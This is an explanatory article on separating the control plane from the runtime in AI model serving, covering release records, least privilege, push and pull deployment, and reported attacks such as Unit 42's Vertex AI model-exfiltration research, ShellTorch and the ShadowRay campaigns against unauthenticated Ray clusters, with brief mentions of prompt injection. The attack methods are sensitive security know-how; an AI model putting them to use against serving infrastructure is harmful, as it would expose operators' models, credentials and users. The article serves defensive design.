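# Separating the control plane from the runtime in AI model serving: registries, approvals, credentials and rollback

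## Model runtimes, control planes and what each one holds

Model serving means keeping a trained AI model running so that other software can send it requests and get answers. The model runtime is the software and servers that load the model and compute the answers. The control plane sets which model the runtime loads, with which settings and permissions, and records those decisions. It may be an engineer with a script, or a large system with a database of versions and a queue of approvals.

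In a small installation, the control plane and runtime can run in one process on one machine. Larger operators tend to separate them, and engineers disagree about whether the split should also be a security boundary, so that someone who breaks into the runtime still cannot change what it runs. Some want the control plane outside the runtime. Some manage models through the serving software and rely on a trusted network to keep outsiders away. Others worry more about the control plane, since a central system that can change every server is an attractive target. The choice affects how safely an operator can undo a bad update and how much damage someone could do with one administrator's account.

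### From weights to an answer

A stored language model is a set of files, the largest of which hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. When a server starts, it fetches the files from storage and copies the weights into the memory of its processors. AIBrix, an open-source system for running language models on Kubernetes (the standard software for managing programs across many machines), uses a small helper program beside each inference engine for this job. The helper downloads weights from the public model site Hugging Face or from cloud storage, and it also loads and unloads adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a base model's behaviour. LoRA is the most common kind of adapter. Any file or image that the runtime loads is an artifact.

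In AIBrix, a gateway receives each request, identifies the requested model, checks the caller's access token if the operator has enabled that check, picks a ready server and forwards the request directly to the engine there. The serving software puts the user's text into a prompt template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. A tokenizer then splits the result into numbered fragments called tokens. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and sampling settings control how each token is chosen. For example, a higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen.

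Filters may act on requests or on responses. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes automated safety checks on every request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. For biology, these checks include safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier fires, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. The response therefore does not always come from the model the caller named.

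### Planes in routers and in clouds

The word "plane" comes from network routers. A router's data plane reads each packet's destination, looks it up in a table and sends the packet out of the matching port. The control plane works out what the table should contain, largely by exchanging messages with other routers about which paths exist. *SDN* (Haleplidis and colleagues, 2015), a reference document on network terminology, adds a management plane, through which operators configure, monitor and maintain the devices.

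Haleplidis and colleagues distinguish the control plane from the management plane by speed, persistence and location. A control plane sends updates within milliseconds, while a management plane reacts over minutes, hours or days. Control-plane state, such as a routing decision, is short-lived, but a device's configuration, which the management plane handles, has to survive a reboot. Control traditionally ran on the device itself and management ran centrally, though Haleplidis and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is less clear in newer networks with a central controller.

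By these tests, most of what AI engineers call a control plane is a management plane. A firm might replace a model every few weeks. A person usually starts the change, and the record of the change has to last longer than any server it applies to. Choosing a server for each request happens at network speed, but AIBrix counts that as part of the data plane.

Cloud companies adopted the two-way split and merged the management plane into the control plane. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines a control plane as the administrative interfaces customers use to create, read, update, delete and list resources. The data plane performs the service's main function. Launching a virtual machine is a control-plane action, and the running machine belongs to the data plane. AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simpler than its control planes, arguing that systems with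 fewer parts fail less often. Its hosted-model service, Amazon Bedrock, uses the same split. AWS's *API reference overview* lists a "bedrock" endpoint for managing, training and deploying models and a "bedrock-runtime" endpoint for sending them requests.

### Three current uses of "control plane"

AI products attach the term to at least three different things, and much confusion in vendors' material comes from sliding between them.

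In model serving, the oldest use of "control plane" is for the system that manages deployments. KServe's *Control Plane* describes a typical example from an open-source serving platform. An engineer submits a description of the service they want. KServe's controllers check it against policy, turn it into running programs and network routes, adjust the number of copies to the load, roll out new versions and return to old ones on command. All of this runs independently of the data plane, which does the inference. AIBrix divides the planes in nearly the same way, and no inference traffic passes through its controllers. But its control plane also includes a helper that downloads weights and loads adapters right beside the engine, so the division between planes does not always separate machines.

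Vendors of hosted platforms use "control plane" for a console that they run while the customer's models stay elsewhere. JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and scanning program builds, hosts the control plane of its machine-learning product and limits it to metadata (versions, parameters and the status of each deployment). The data plane handles all work involving sensitive material, and customers can run it inside their own cloud account. It covers much more than a router's data plane because it includes training jobs, prediction logs and the model repository. Qwak, the earlier documentation of the same product, also puts the repository there. In such a product, the registry is split between the vendor, which holds the list of versions, and the customer, which holds the files.

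Gateways sit between a company's applications and the models they call. LiteLLM's *What Is an AI Gateway?* describes its product as a "centralized control plane" that authenticates each caller, redacts personal data, picks a model, attaches the model provider's key and logs the result. Mozilla.ai (2026), in *What is an LLM control plane?*, would reserve the term for gateways that decide whether a request should run at all, for instance by blocking it once a budget is spent. Mozilla.ai, which sells such a product, admits that people use these words loosely. It also says that an LLM control plane sits in the path of every prompt, completion and credential. In a router, that position would make it part of the data plane, and KServe's *Data Plane* places request routing and rate limits there. Envoy AI Gateway's *System Architecture Overview* divides a single gateway into controllers that configure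 it and a proxy that carries traffic. The term is still spreading, with Microsoft (2026) marketing Agent 365 as a control plane for observing and governing AI agents.

From here on, "control plane" has the first of these meanings: the systems that decide what the runtime loads, with which settings and permissions, and that record those decisions. A gateway belongs with the runtime because requests pass through it, but the control plane decides which rules the gateway applies.

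### A firm moves from release 7 to release 8

Suppose a firm runs an assistant on a model with 70 billion parameters. Each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights fill 140 GB. Forty servers each hold a full copy, and together they answer 500 requests a second. If the load spreads evenly, each server answers 12.5 requests a second, so a fault on one server would affect about 45,000 requests an hour.

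The firm runs release 7 and wants to move to release 8, which has newly trained weights. Every server must fetch and load another 140 GB, or 5.6 TB across the fleet. Unless the firm stops the service or keeps a second fleet ready, it will update the servers a few at a time. During the update, some users will get answers from release 7 and others from release 8.

A release is the set of artifacts and settings that determine how the deployed model behaves. The release in the example has ten parts.

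| Part | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | The 140 GB of numbers that training produced |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules that turn text into tokens and back |
| Prompt template | The markup that separates instructions, user's turns and model's turns |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the firm puts ahead of every conversation |
| Adapter | Extra weights that tune the base model to the firm's work |
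| Safety classifier | A smaller model that screens requests, answers or both |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, related cut-offs and limits on output length |
| Routing rule | The rule that sends each request to a particular server or model |
| Tool permissions | The list of databases, programs and outside services the model may use |
| Serving image | The packaged inference engine with its libraries and compiled code |

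Measurements that hold the weights fixed suggest that the other nine items are part of the model too, rather than packaging for the weights. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran the official weights of several open models on its own machines and compared the results with those of commercial hosts serving the same models. On a tool-calling test, its reference copy of gpt-oss-120b scored 37%, while some hosts scored 22%. For GLM-5.2, the strictest limits on output length cut scores on a scientific reasoning test to half the reference score or less. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so commercial hosting does not always lower scores.

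Sampling settings cause much of this trouble. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of the strange benchmark scores that users reported for K2 Thinking to misused sampling parameters. These settings can also change without anyone at the firm editing them. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the inference engine by default takes some sampling values from a configuration file in the model's own repository, and OpenVINO's *OpenAI API chat/completions endpoint* documents the same behaviour in another server. If the firm in the example relies on those defaults, downloading the weights for release 8 could also change its temperature setting. Templates are just as easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that wrongly formatted prompts can cause cascading problems in the model's output.

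Anthropic has published two accounts of quality problems that arose outside the model weights. On April 16, 2026, it added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped final responses at 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that the company withdrew the instruction on April 20 and that its inference layer had worked normally throughout.

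The earlier episode involved routing and the serving stack. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on August 5, 2025, and a load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share. It peaked at 16% in the worst hour of August 31 (InfoQ, 2025). In the forty-server example, those shares would be 4 and 80 requests a second. The routing error overlapped with two other faults, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output and a compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Because the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, the reports did not point to a particular cause.

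An operator who wants to know exactly what "release 8" means therefore has to write all ten parts down. They can do this in a release record, which is a signed list of the release's settings, artifact digests and approvals, with an expiry date. A digest is a cryptographic hash that identifies a file by its exact content. The infrastructure can then run an admission check, which a release must pass before any server starts it.

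### Five kinds of state in dispute

Moving to release 8 uses five sets of stored information. The disagreement over separation is largely about where to keep each set and who may change it.

The model registry is a database that records the origin, status and storage location of each model version. In the example, it might list release 7 as in production and release 8 as a candidate.

Configuration and policy include the settings inside a release and the rules around it, such as how many servers run it and which applications may call it. KServe's admission checks can reject a proposed deployment that breaks such rules, and can also fill in missing settings. The runtime needs a copy of these settings and rules to work from. If the control plane fails, the forty servers may be able to keep running on their last known good state, the most recent valid instructions they hold.

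Approvals record who agreed that release 8 may serve users. In JFrog's *Control and Data Planes*, a user asks to deploy a particular version, and the control plane checks that the user has permission and that the version has passed its security gates. It orders the data plane to fetch and start the artifact only after both checks pass.

Secrets are the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to whoever holds them. The servers need access to the storage that holds the weights, and the assistant's tools may need database logins. AIBrix manages API keys and secrets in the same web console as its model catalogue. An operator can replace some stored secrets with workload identity, a short-lived credential that the infrastructure issues to a running program. People also hold access. An administrator who could replace the weights on all forty servers at any hour has a standing privilege, a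 permission that stays active when nobody is using it.

Vulnerability state is the current record of which artifacts and servers have known flaws, and of what may still run. JFrog's data plane scans each model after building it and reports the result to the control plane. But a clean scan can only rule out flaws known that day, and researchers may find a new one in release 7's serving image months later. That complicates rollback, the return of a service to an earlier release. If release 8 gives bad answers, the firm will want release 7 back quickly. An attacker who knows about the flaw may also want release 7 running. Tricking a system into running an old version with known flaws is called a rollback attack.

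## The case for keeping administration outside the runtime

Engineers who want the control plane outside the runtime tend to worry about an attacker who has already broken into a server that answers requests.

A runtime uses complicated software to process input from strangers, so its operator should assume that someone will eventually break in. That input includes model files, which many Python programs store in a format called pickle. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) explains that a pickle file can run any code its maker chose as soon as a program loads it, before any check on the contents. Even when the serving software has no flaw, instructions hidden in a document can redirect a model that has tools (an attack called prompt injection). Some operators also leave a management interface open to the network.

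Whoever takes over a component gains its permissions. When a server requests a file from a storage service, the service checks the server's credential, which is the same whether the firm's code or an intruder's code presents it.

The runtime should therefore have no permission to change the records that govern it. Suppose the servers in the example firm could edit the model registry, the approvals and the logs. An intruder on one server could register a tampered model, mark it as approved and delete the traces. Even after discovering the break-in, the firm would struggle to rebuild the server, because it would need those same records to work out which release to restore.

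The argument is about permissions, so separate hardware is not enough. A control plane in another building adds little protection if the runtime has the control plane's administrator password. Operators who rely on a trusted network mostly disagree with the argument's starting point, because they think a break-in is unlikely enough to accept the risk.

### Least privilege and the second key

Much of this reasoning goes back to 1975. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, listed eight design principles for computer protection. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from any one break-in and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a permission.

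Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open one lock. Different people or programs can then hold the keys, so deceiving or corrupting one of them is not enough. The firm could apply this by having its infrastructure start release 8 only if the registry lists it and a separate approval system has signed it, since an intruder on a server would control neither the registry nor the approval system.

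Saltzer and Schroeder also had reason to expect break-ins. Penetration tests on many general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They were writing about shared computers of the 1970s, but an inference server is also a large program that handles many people's requests.

One of their hardware examples parallels the modern argument. In a simple shared computer, a register sets the range of memory addresses that the current program may use. The register would protect nothing if any program could load it with any value, so only a supervisor program running in a privileged state may load it. In model serving, the runtime corresponds to the ordinary program and the release record corresponds to the register.

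Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that detection could substitute for prevention, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage to stored data and the records of tampering. That is a good reason to send logs off the server as events happen, under a permission that allows new entries but no edits. Still, they offered their principles as warnings and treated a violation as a reason to review a design carefully. A small firm that runs everything in one process has not necessarily made a mistake, but it should be able to explain the choice.

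### Counting what an intruder can reach

A graph makes the argument easier to check. Draw a point for each server, account and asset, and an arrow from u to v when holding u gives use of v. The reach of the runtime r is then

R(r) = {v : some path of arrows leads from r to v}.

The path may have any number of steps. If A is the set of assets the firm wants to protect, the figure of interest is how many members of A are in R(r).

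This analysis covers one server in the example firm and eight other assets: the weight store, the registry, the approvals, the policy settings, the vulnerability record, the key store, the logs and the other runtimes (39 servers, counted as one asset). Many firms begin with a single service account that every program shares. Arrows then lead from the server to the account and from the account to all eight assets. If the account can write as well as read, an intruder on the server can change all eight.

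The server can instead have its own identity, with permission only to read the files of release 7 in the weight store, where the control plane also places the signed release record, and to append entries to the logs. The intruder can then reach two of the eight assets. They can copy one release and add false log entries, but cannot change anything already stored.

A small exception can undo this separation. For example, an engineer might let the server read the key store because the assistant's tools need a database login. If the store also contains the administrator passwords for the other seven systems, the server can use them to reach all eight assets again.

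| Permissions of the server | Direct permissions | Assets within reach | Assets with contents an intruder could change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared service account | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One release, append-only logs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One release, append-only logs, whole key store | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Counting only direct permissions would make the last design look nearly as safe as the one above it. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same problem with a user called O'Hara and a file called X. A reviewer must check whether O'Hara has access to the file, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, and whether O'Hara can change who may change that list.

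On a fixed graph, a computer can answer such questions quickly by following every arrow. Real systems also let people and programs create accounts and grant permissions, which adds arrows while the system runs. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that, even under weak assumptions, no algorithm can always decide whether someone could acquire a particular right. Later researchers found fast algorithms for some restricted systems. The firm should therefore deny the runtime any permission to grant permissions. Administrators will still change the graph, but an intruder on a server will not be able to use the server's own rights to add arrows.

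The count treats all assets as equal, though losing the weights might hurt the firm far more than losing the other seven. It also misses software flaws, because its arrows represent only permissions. All forty servers run the same serving image, so a malicious request that breaks into one could probably break into the rest, whatever their permissions.

### Models that reached other models on Vertex AI

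Unit 42's *ModeLeak* traced such connections through Google's Vertex AI, a commercial platform for training and serving models. The Hacker News (2024) reported the finding in November and named the researchers as Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

They worked in their own test project. They took an ordinary model, altered its container image to open a command line for them, imported the model into the model registry and deployed it. Their code then ran under a service account called "custom-online-prediction". Their attempts to create, delete or update resources failed because the account could only read.

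Read access was enough to copy the models. The account could list the project's clusters (groups of machines) and the programs on them, including other teams' deployments. With the account's token, the researchers downloaded the images of all the models deployed in the project. They then copied the storage folders that held the model files, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Google's console had greyed out the export button for those models, but the serving account's storage permission still gave access to the adapters.

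The same research found that training jobs could give broader access. Anyone with only the permission to create a custom job could run code as a Google-managed account that could create, delete, read and write all the project's storage buckets. This account is similar to the shared account in the firm's example.

Unit 42 says Google fixed these specific issues but does not describe the fixes. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for the platform contain no entry for the finding. By early 2026, code in a serving container could again read other deployments' models. Hadad, also of Unit 42, used a different method to gain this access. Google's Python library uploaded models to a storage bucket with a predictable name, and an attacker could create that bucket first, in a separate project. In the test, the attacker's program replaced the uploaded model with a malicious one about 1.4 seconds after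 the upload, roughly a second before Google's service read the file. When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and obtained a token for an account again called "custom-online-prediction".

That token gave access to the model files of other deployments, including one complete model with its trained weights. Google's fixes, completed on April 15, 2026, add a random element to the bucket's name and check who owns the bucket, which closes the upload route. Hadad lists no fix that reduces what the account may read. The swap would have worked even against a well-separated runtime, because the attacker tampered with the model before it reached the server. Narrow permissions would have limited what the attacker could then steal through the malicious model.

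Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) reports that the default identity of an AI agent deployed on Vertex AI could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download some of Google's private container images. Google told the researchers that separate controls stop that identity from altering production images. If so, an intruder could have learned a great deal about the platform without being able to change what other customers ran. Google also revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default identity with a custom account that has only the permissions the agent needs, which leaves each customer responsible for restricting access.

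### Pulling instructions and pushing them

The way instructions reach the servers also affects how far a break-in can spread. In a push design with 40 servers, the control plane logs in to each server to change it, so it needs credentials that can replace the software on all of them. PlatformCon's *When hub-and-spoke GitOps becomes a security risk at scale* (2026) describes how, at companies with hundreds of clusters, a break-in at the central hub puts the whole fleet at risk. If the control plane logs in with a reusable password or token, an intruder who controls one server can also capture it and try it on the other 39.

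In a pull design, a small agent on each server fetches instructions and applies them locally. The server needs permission to read its instructions, but the control plane needs no login on the server. The best-known version is GitOps, in which operators write the desired state of their systems into a version-controlled repository and agents make the systems match it. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, contrasts this with older practice, where the system that builds the software also needs access to production.

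Red Hat documents both push and pull designs for Argo CD, a common GitOps tool, and advises newcomers to start with push. The pull version, argocd-agent, has a central component that authenticates the agents that connect to it, sends them configuration and receives their status reports. This component typically needs only limited privileges on its own cluster.

Kubernetes has narrowed the access of its own components in the same way. Every machine in a cluster runs an agent, the kubelet, which reads from a central service what it should run. In version 1.6, each kubelet could read every secret in the cluster and modify the records of every other machine, so one compromised machine exposed them all. Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization* describes the current design, in which a kubelet reads its own machine's record, the programs assigned to that machine and the secrets those programs need.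 To limit what a kubelet can write about other machines, the administrator has to enable an additional plug-in.

codecentric, a software consultancy, doubts that pull is inherently safer. A good secret-management system can protect the credentials that push requires, and the pulling agent is itself a program with the power to change things inside the cluster. Helm, a packaging tool for Kubernetes, removed a similar in-cluster agent called Tiller in its third version because of security concerns. The objection is fair, and it means that the agent needs a separate identity from the inference engine. Otherwise an intruder in the engine gains the agent's power to install software. AIBrix's helper, which loads adapters right beside the engine, is the kind of component where this matters. But an agent with rights on one server is still a smaller prize than a hub with rights on forty.

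When agents pull their instructions, whoever writes those instructions still decides what the fleet runs, but this design can limit the control plane's authority to a narrow set of commands. If the agents accept only release records signed with a key kept outside the control plane, an intruder in the control plane can choose any signed release, including old ones with known flaws, but cannot create a new one.

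Withdrawing a release also takes time. If each of the firm's servers checks for instructions once a minute, at scattered times, the order to withdraw takes 30 seconds on average to arrive. At 500 requests a second, the fleet answers about 15,000 requests from the withdrawn release in the meantime. On a compromised server the order may have no effect, because the intruder can stop the agent. The firm therefore needs a way to cut off the server without relying on the agent, such as blocking the server's network traffic or letting its credentials expire.

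### Two designs from 2026

The two recent proposals described here apply this separation directly to AI systems, though neither has tested it under demanding conditions. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) deals with AI agents, so its design mostly governs what the firm's release record lists as tool permissions. The control plane sits in a trusted zone that the agents cannot reach. It writes the policies and sends them to sidecars, small programs that run beside each agent and intercept its messages, tool calls and file access. A sidecar can allow an action, remove sensitive data from it, refuse it or refer it to a person.

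Fixed rules handle the clear cases, such as whether an agent may use a given tool. A second component judges cases that depend on context. For example, an agent might have permission to contact a restaurant-booking service but no good reason to send it medical details. Tran and colleagues argue that an agent cannot reliably block its own leaks, since a manipulated agent would be enforcing the rules on itself. They require all traffic to pass through the enforcement point, a condition they borrow from earlier network designs.

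The paper presents a reference design, with no implementation or measurements. It acknowledges that an attacker could feed false context to the component that makes the judgements, and that the sidecar cannot monitor data after it leaves the company. The boundary also appears to have a gap, because each agent declares its own role and trust level when it registers at startup, and the control plane derives the agent's permissions from that declaration. Elsewhere the paper requires a trusted authority to issue permissions, so anyone who builds the system would have to verify what the agent declares.

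*Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype of a shared platform where Finnish companies and universities can try out AI services. Its requirements were drawn from interviews at three companies. The control plane handles identity, approvals, permissions and audit logs, and it checks the user's token, role, organisation and project before any request goes through. Models run in separately deployed services behind a gateway, partly so that heavy workloads cannot slow down the administrative functions.

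Waseem and colleagues manually tested these checks by attempting administrative actions without the right role, trying to reach another organisation's resources and calling services without permission. The control plane rejected the requests, and the logs recorded the security-relevant events. The team acknowledges that the main components had no comprehensive automated tests, that the computing hardware was simulated, and that the credentials for outside services were stored in environment variables, which are settings a running program can read.

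Those tests simulated an ordinary user coming in through the normal entry point. The argument for separation concerns an intruder who is already inside a model server and tries to change the control plane from there, which the team did not test. The architecture also places the model registry in the execution layer, next to the inference service, so a compromised inference service might be able to change the list of models, depending on the permissions between the two. The prototype is decent evidence that a small team can put approvals and logging in one place and enforce them, but it provides little evidence of how well the arrangement would withstand a break-in.

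### What an intruder can still do

Even a perfectly separated runtime has to read the weights to compute answers. An intruder on one of the firm's servers can therefore copy all 140 GB, which takes under two minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

Controls outside the server can slow an intruder who is copying the weights. If an average answer is 2 kB, a server that handles 12.5 requests a second needs to send only about 25 kB a second. With outbound traffic capped at that rate, copying the weights from one server would take about 65 days, though an intruder who had broken into all forty servers could divide the work and finish in under two days. Copying a 200 MB adapter from a single server would take a little over two hours, and the adapter may contain most of what is particular to the firm.

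The intruder can also read users' prompts and use whatever tools the assistant has. Append-only logs preserve the entries from before the break-in, but the server writes the later ones, so the intruder can make them look normal. If a gateway keeps its own record of requests and answers, the firm can compare the server's logs with that record.

Finally, the intruder controls the answers. The server can return altered text to about 45,000 requests an hour even when the registry, approvals and release record are all correct. The firm can send test questions from outside and compare the replies with those of a clean copy. This works less well if the intruder can recognise the test questions and alter only the other replies.

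## The case for managing models inside the serving software on a trusted network

Many engineers see nothing wrong with loading and replacing models by sending commands straight to the serving software. A research team may try ten versions of a model in a day, and a product team may keep a separate adapter for each customer, so both want a server that changes models quickly on command. They rely on the surrounding network to control access, with a firewall to block outsiders and a gateway to check the callers that get through.

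NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* describes this arrangement for Triton, an inference server that NVIDIA designed mainly as one component of a larger system. A gateway in front of Triton handles authorization, encryption and load balancing, and passes on only the requests it has validated. A company that already runs such a gateway for its other software might gain little from adding separate logins to each inference server, and it would have to keep them consistent with the gateway's.

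Speed is another reason to rely on a trusted network. When a model is too large for one machine, several machines share the work and constantly exchange data while generating an answer. vLLM, an inference engine, uses PyTorch's communication software for some of this traffic. vLLM's *Security* explains that PyTorch's developers left authorization out of that software for performance reasons. The software also sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere, so vLLM's developers tell operators to put the machines on an isolated network.

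### What direct control makes possible

Suppose the example firm wants a version of its assistant for each of 50 departments. Fifty complete models of 140 GB each would need 7 TB of memory. One base model with fifty adapters of 200 MB each would need 150 GB, plus some working space. A new adapter would reach a server in about 0.16 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

That advantage depends on adding the adapter while the server runs. If the server had to restart and fetch its weights again, it would be out of service for at least 112 seconds, and about 1,400 requests would have to go elsewhere. With fifty departments that each update their adapter once a week, the firm would restart every server about seven times a day.

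Reinforcement learning needs even faster changes. A model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and a training program adjusts the weights before the next round. vLLM has commands that transfer the new weights into a running engine. These updates are too frequent for a person to reasonably approve each one.

Direct control also leaves fewer systems to maintain. A separate registry, approval service and signing system can each fail and stop a deployment, and a small team may have nobody to look after them. If the same three people train the models, run the servers and approve the releases, an approval step adds delay but little protection.

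### How Triton, vLLM and Ray handle commands

Triton reads its models from a folder called the model repository. NVIDIA's *Model Management* describes three control modes, one of which the operator picks at startup. In the default mode, "none", Triton loads everything in the folder when it starts, ignores later changes and returns an error for any command to load a model. In explicit mode, callers can load and unload models by command. In poll mode, Triton checks the folder at intervals and loads whatever has changed.

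Poll mode allows the smoothest replacement. Triton keeps serving the old model until the new one is ready, and keeps the old one if the new one fails to load. But NVIDIA advises against this mode in production, because Triton may check the folder while someone is still copying files into it. In explicit mode, NVIDIA tells operators to unload a model before loading its update, which leaves a gap in service on that machine. An operator who wants both a controlled change and no interruption therefore needs a second server to take the traffic, which reduces the benefit of swapping in place.

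NVIDIA keeps run-time model changes off by default because some of Triton's backends, the components that run particular kinds of model, execute code stored alongside the model. That code can use the files, credentials and network access of the process that runs it, so someone with permission to add a model may be able to run any program on the server. Operators who need run-time loading can set a separate shared secret for the model-control commands, so that an application with access to inference cannot change the model.

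vLLM separates these permissions less cleanly. Run-time adapter loading is off until the operator changes two settings. Once it is on, the command to load an adapter requires the same API key as an ordinary question to the model. If twenty of the firm's applications hold that key, an attacker who steals it from any of them could unload the firm's adapter and load a different one that the server can read. The key only authenticates the caller and does not verify the adapter.

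Other commands need no key even when the operator has set one, including those that pause the server, cancel requests in progress and update the model's weights. An address built for compatibility with Amazon SageMaker is also unguarded, and it handles prompts in the same way as the protected addresses. vLLM's documentation warns against relying on the key alone and recommends a reverse proxy, a server in front of the engine that forwards only the requests on an approved list. The documentation also contradicts itself about one inference address, which it lists both as protected by the key and as a way around it, so an operator should test what the key covers before depending on it.

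Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines, goes further than either of these. It is maintained by Anyscale, and companies use it to train, tune and serve models. A user submits a job and the cluster runs it. According to Ray's *Security*, the software does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit (malicious software that hides in an operating system). Ray's developers tell users to enforce security outside the cluster and to run workloads that need isolation from each other on separate clusters.

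vLLM can use Ray to spread a model across machines, and its developers then treat the whole cluster as a single trust domain. By default, vLLM copies nearly all the environment variables of its main process to the other machines. These may include the tokens it uses to download models or reach cloud storage. An operator who wanted to confine those tokens to one machine has to list them by name in a configuration file or keep them out of the main process's environment.

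### Anyscale's defence of Ray

Bishop Fox (2023), a security company, reported to Anyscale in August 2023 that Ray required no login by default. Anyone who could reach the dashboard, Ray's web interface for monitoring and submitting jobs, could run commands on every machine in the cluster. Ray had an optional mode that authenticated connections with certificates, but even then an administrator could not give one user read-only access and another permission to submit jobs.

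Anyscale's reply, *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), covers five reported flaws (CVEs are entries in a public catalogue of such flaws). Anyscale accepted four as bugs, including one that let a malformed web request run code through the dashboard. The company fixed that bug but argued that it had given attackers no new power, since anyone who could send the request could also have used Ray to run the same code in the normal way.

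Anyscale refused to call the fifth issue, the missing login, a vulnerability or even a bug. It had considered adding a login but held back because it feared creating a "facade of security", where users might trust the login and neglect network security. It also acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree, and promised a login in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

The position is coherent, because a single password on a system that runs any code would not protect its users from one another. Whether the design suited the people who actually installed Ray is partly an empirical question, and two series of events provide some evidence.

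### ShellTorch

TorchServe was a popular server for PyTorch models, maintained by Meta and Amazon. It had one address for inference and another for management, through which a caller could register new models. According to its documentation, only programs on the same machine could reach the management address by default.

In 2023 Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, found that this was wrong. The default configuration accepted management commands on every network address of the machine, with no login. TorchServe could also restrict where it fetched models from, but by default it allowed any web address. An outsider could therefore make the server download a malicious model that would run the outsider's code. Oligo named the attack ShellTorch. A third flaw, in how TorchServe read configuration files, also let an outsider run code on the server.

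The flaws affected all versions before 0.8.2. Using a simple scan, Oligo found tens of thousands of IP addresses open to the attack, including many at Fortune 500 companies. One organisation may have several of these addresses, and Oligo described what an attacker could do but did not report a criminal campaign. Still, these servers were not on the isolated network that the design required.

Version 0.8.2 added a warning about the unrestricted downloads but left the behaviour in place. Meta corrected the default management address on October 2, 2023. Ready-made containers from Amazon and Google had the same unsafe default, though other controls in their managed services reduced the exposure.

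### The attacks on Ray clusters

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using Ray's job interface, which required no login, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The oldest trace was from September 5, 2023, more than two months before the missing login became public. Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters. Attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners on expensive graphics processors, and job histories showed that they had copied password files.

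The clusters also held production database passwords, private login keys and tokens for services such as OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Oligo showed that the attackers could reach these credentials, but not that they used all of them. The most worrying for model serving were Hugging Face tokens that let the holder overwrite existing models. An intruder who took one from a cluster could have changed the files that other servers would download later.

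The scale of the attack is uncertain. Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers, but its figure in TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* was around 500 exposed IP addresses. Both can be true because one address may lead to a cluster of many machines. Anyscale told TechTarget that, to its knowledge, none of its own customers had reported related malicious activity. Anyscale then released a tool that lets Ray users check whether outsiders can reach their clusters.

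*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which Oligo found in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers submitted ordinary jobs and then used Ray's scheduler to run their software on every machine in a cluster, so they did not need to break any part of Ray. They used only about 60% of the processors to avoid notice, and removed rival criminals' mining programs.

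Lumelsky and Elbaz give two counts of Ray servers open to the internet in the same article, more than 200,000 and more than 230,000, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Ray's use also grew over those years, so the increase doesn't show that operators became more careless. It does suggest that a well-publicised attack and clear written warnings were not enough to keep Ray off the open internet.

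### Ray adds a login

Anyscale changed its approach in November 2025. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged that Ray had relied on controls in the surrounding infrastructure, which was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". Ray 2.52 introduced a token, a shared secret that every machine and user of a cluster must present. The announcement described it as "opt-out", but operators had to turn it on. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, issued a separate advisory about authentication being off by default and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

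The same release fixed a flaw that shows how a trusted network can fail even when nobody opens a port to the internet. Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where they would expect only local programs to reach it. But a web browser is also a local program, and Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could use it to send commands to Ray. Ray tried to reject browser requests by checking how the sender identified itself, but in Firefox and Safari a page could change that identification. If the attacker also tricked the browser into treating the attacker's site and the local Ray address as the same place, a visit to the page was enough to run commands on the laptop.

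On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam notes that a token would have stopped this kind of attack, because the web page could not have read or guessed it.

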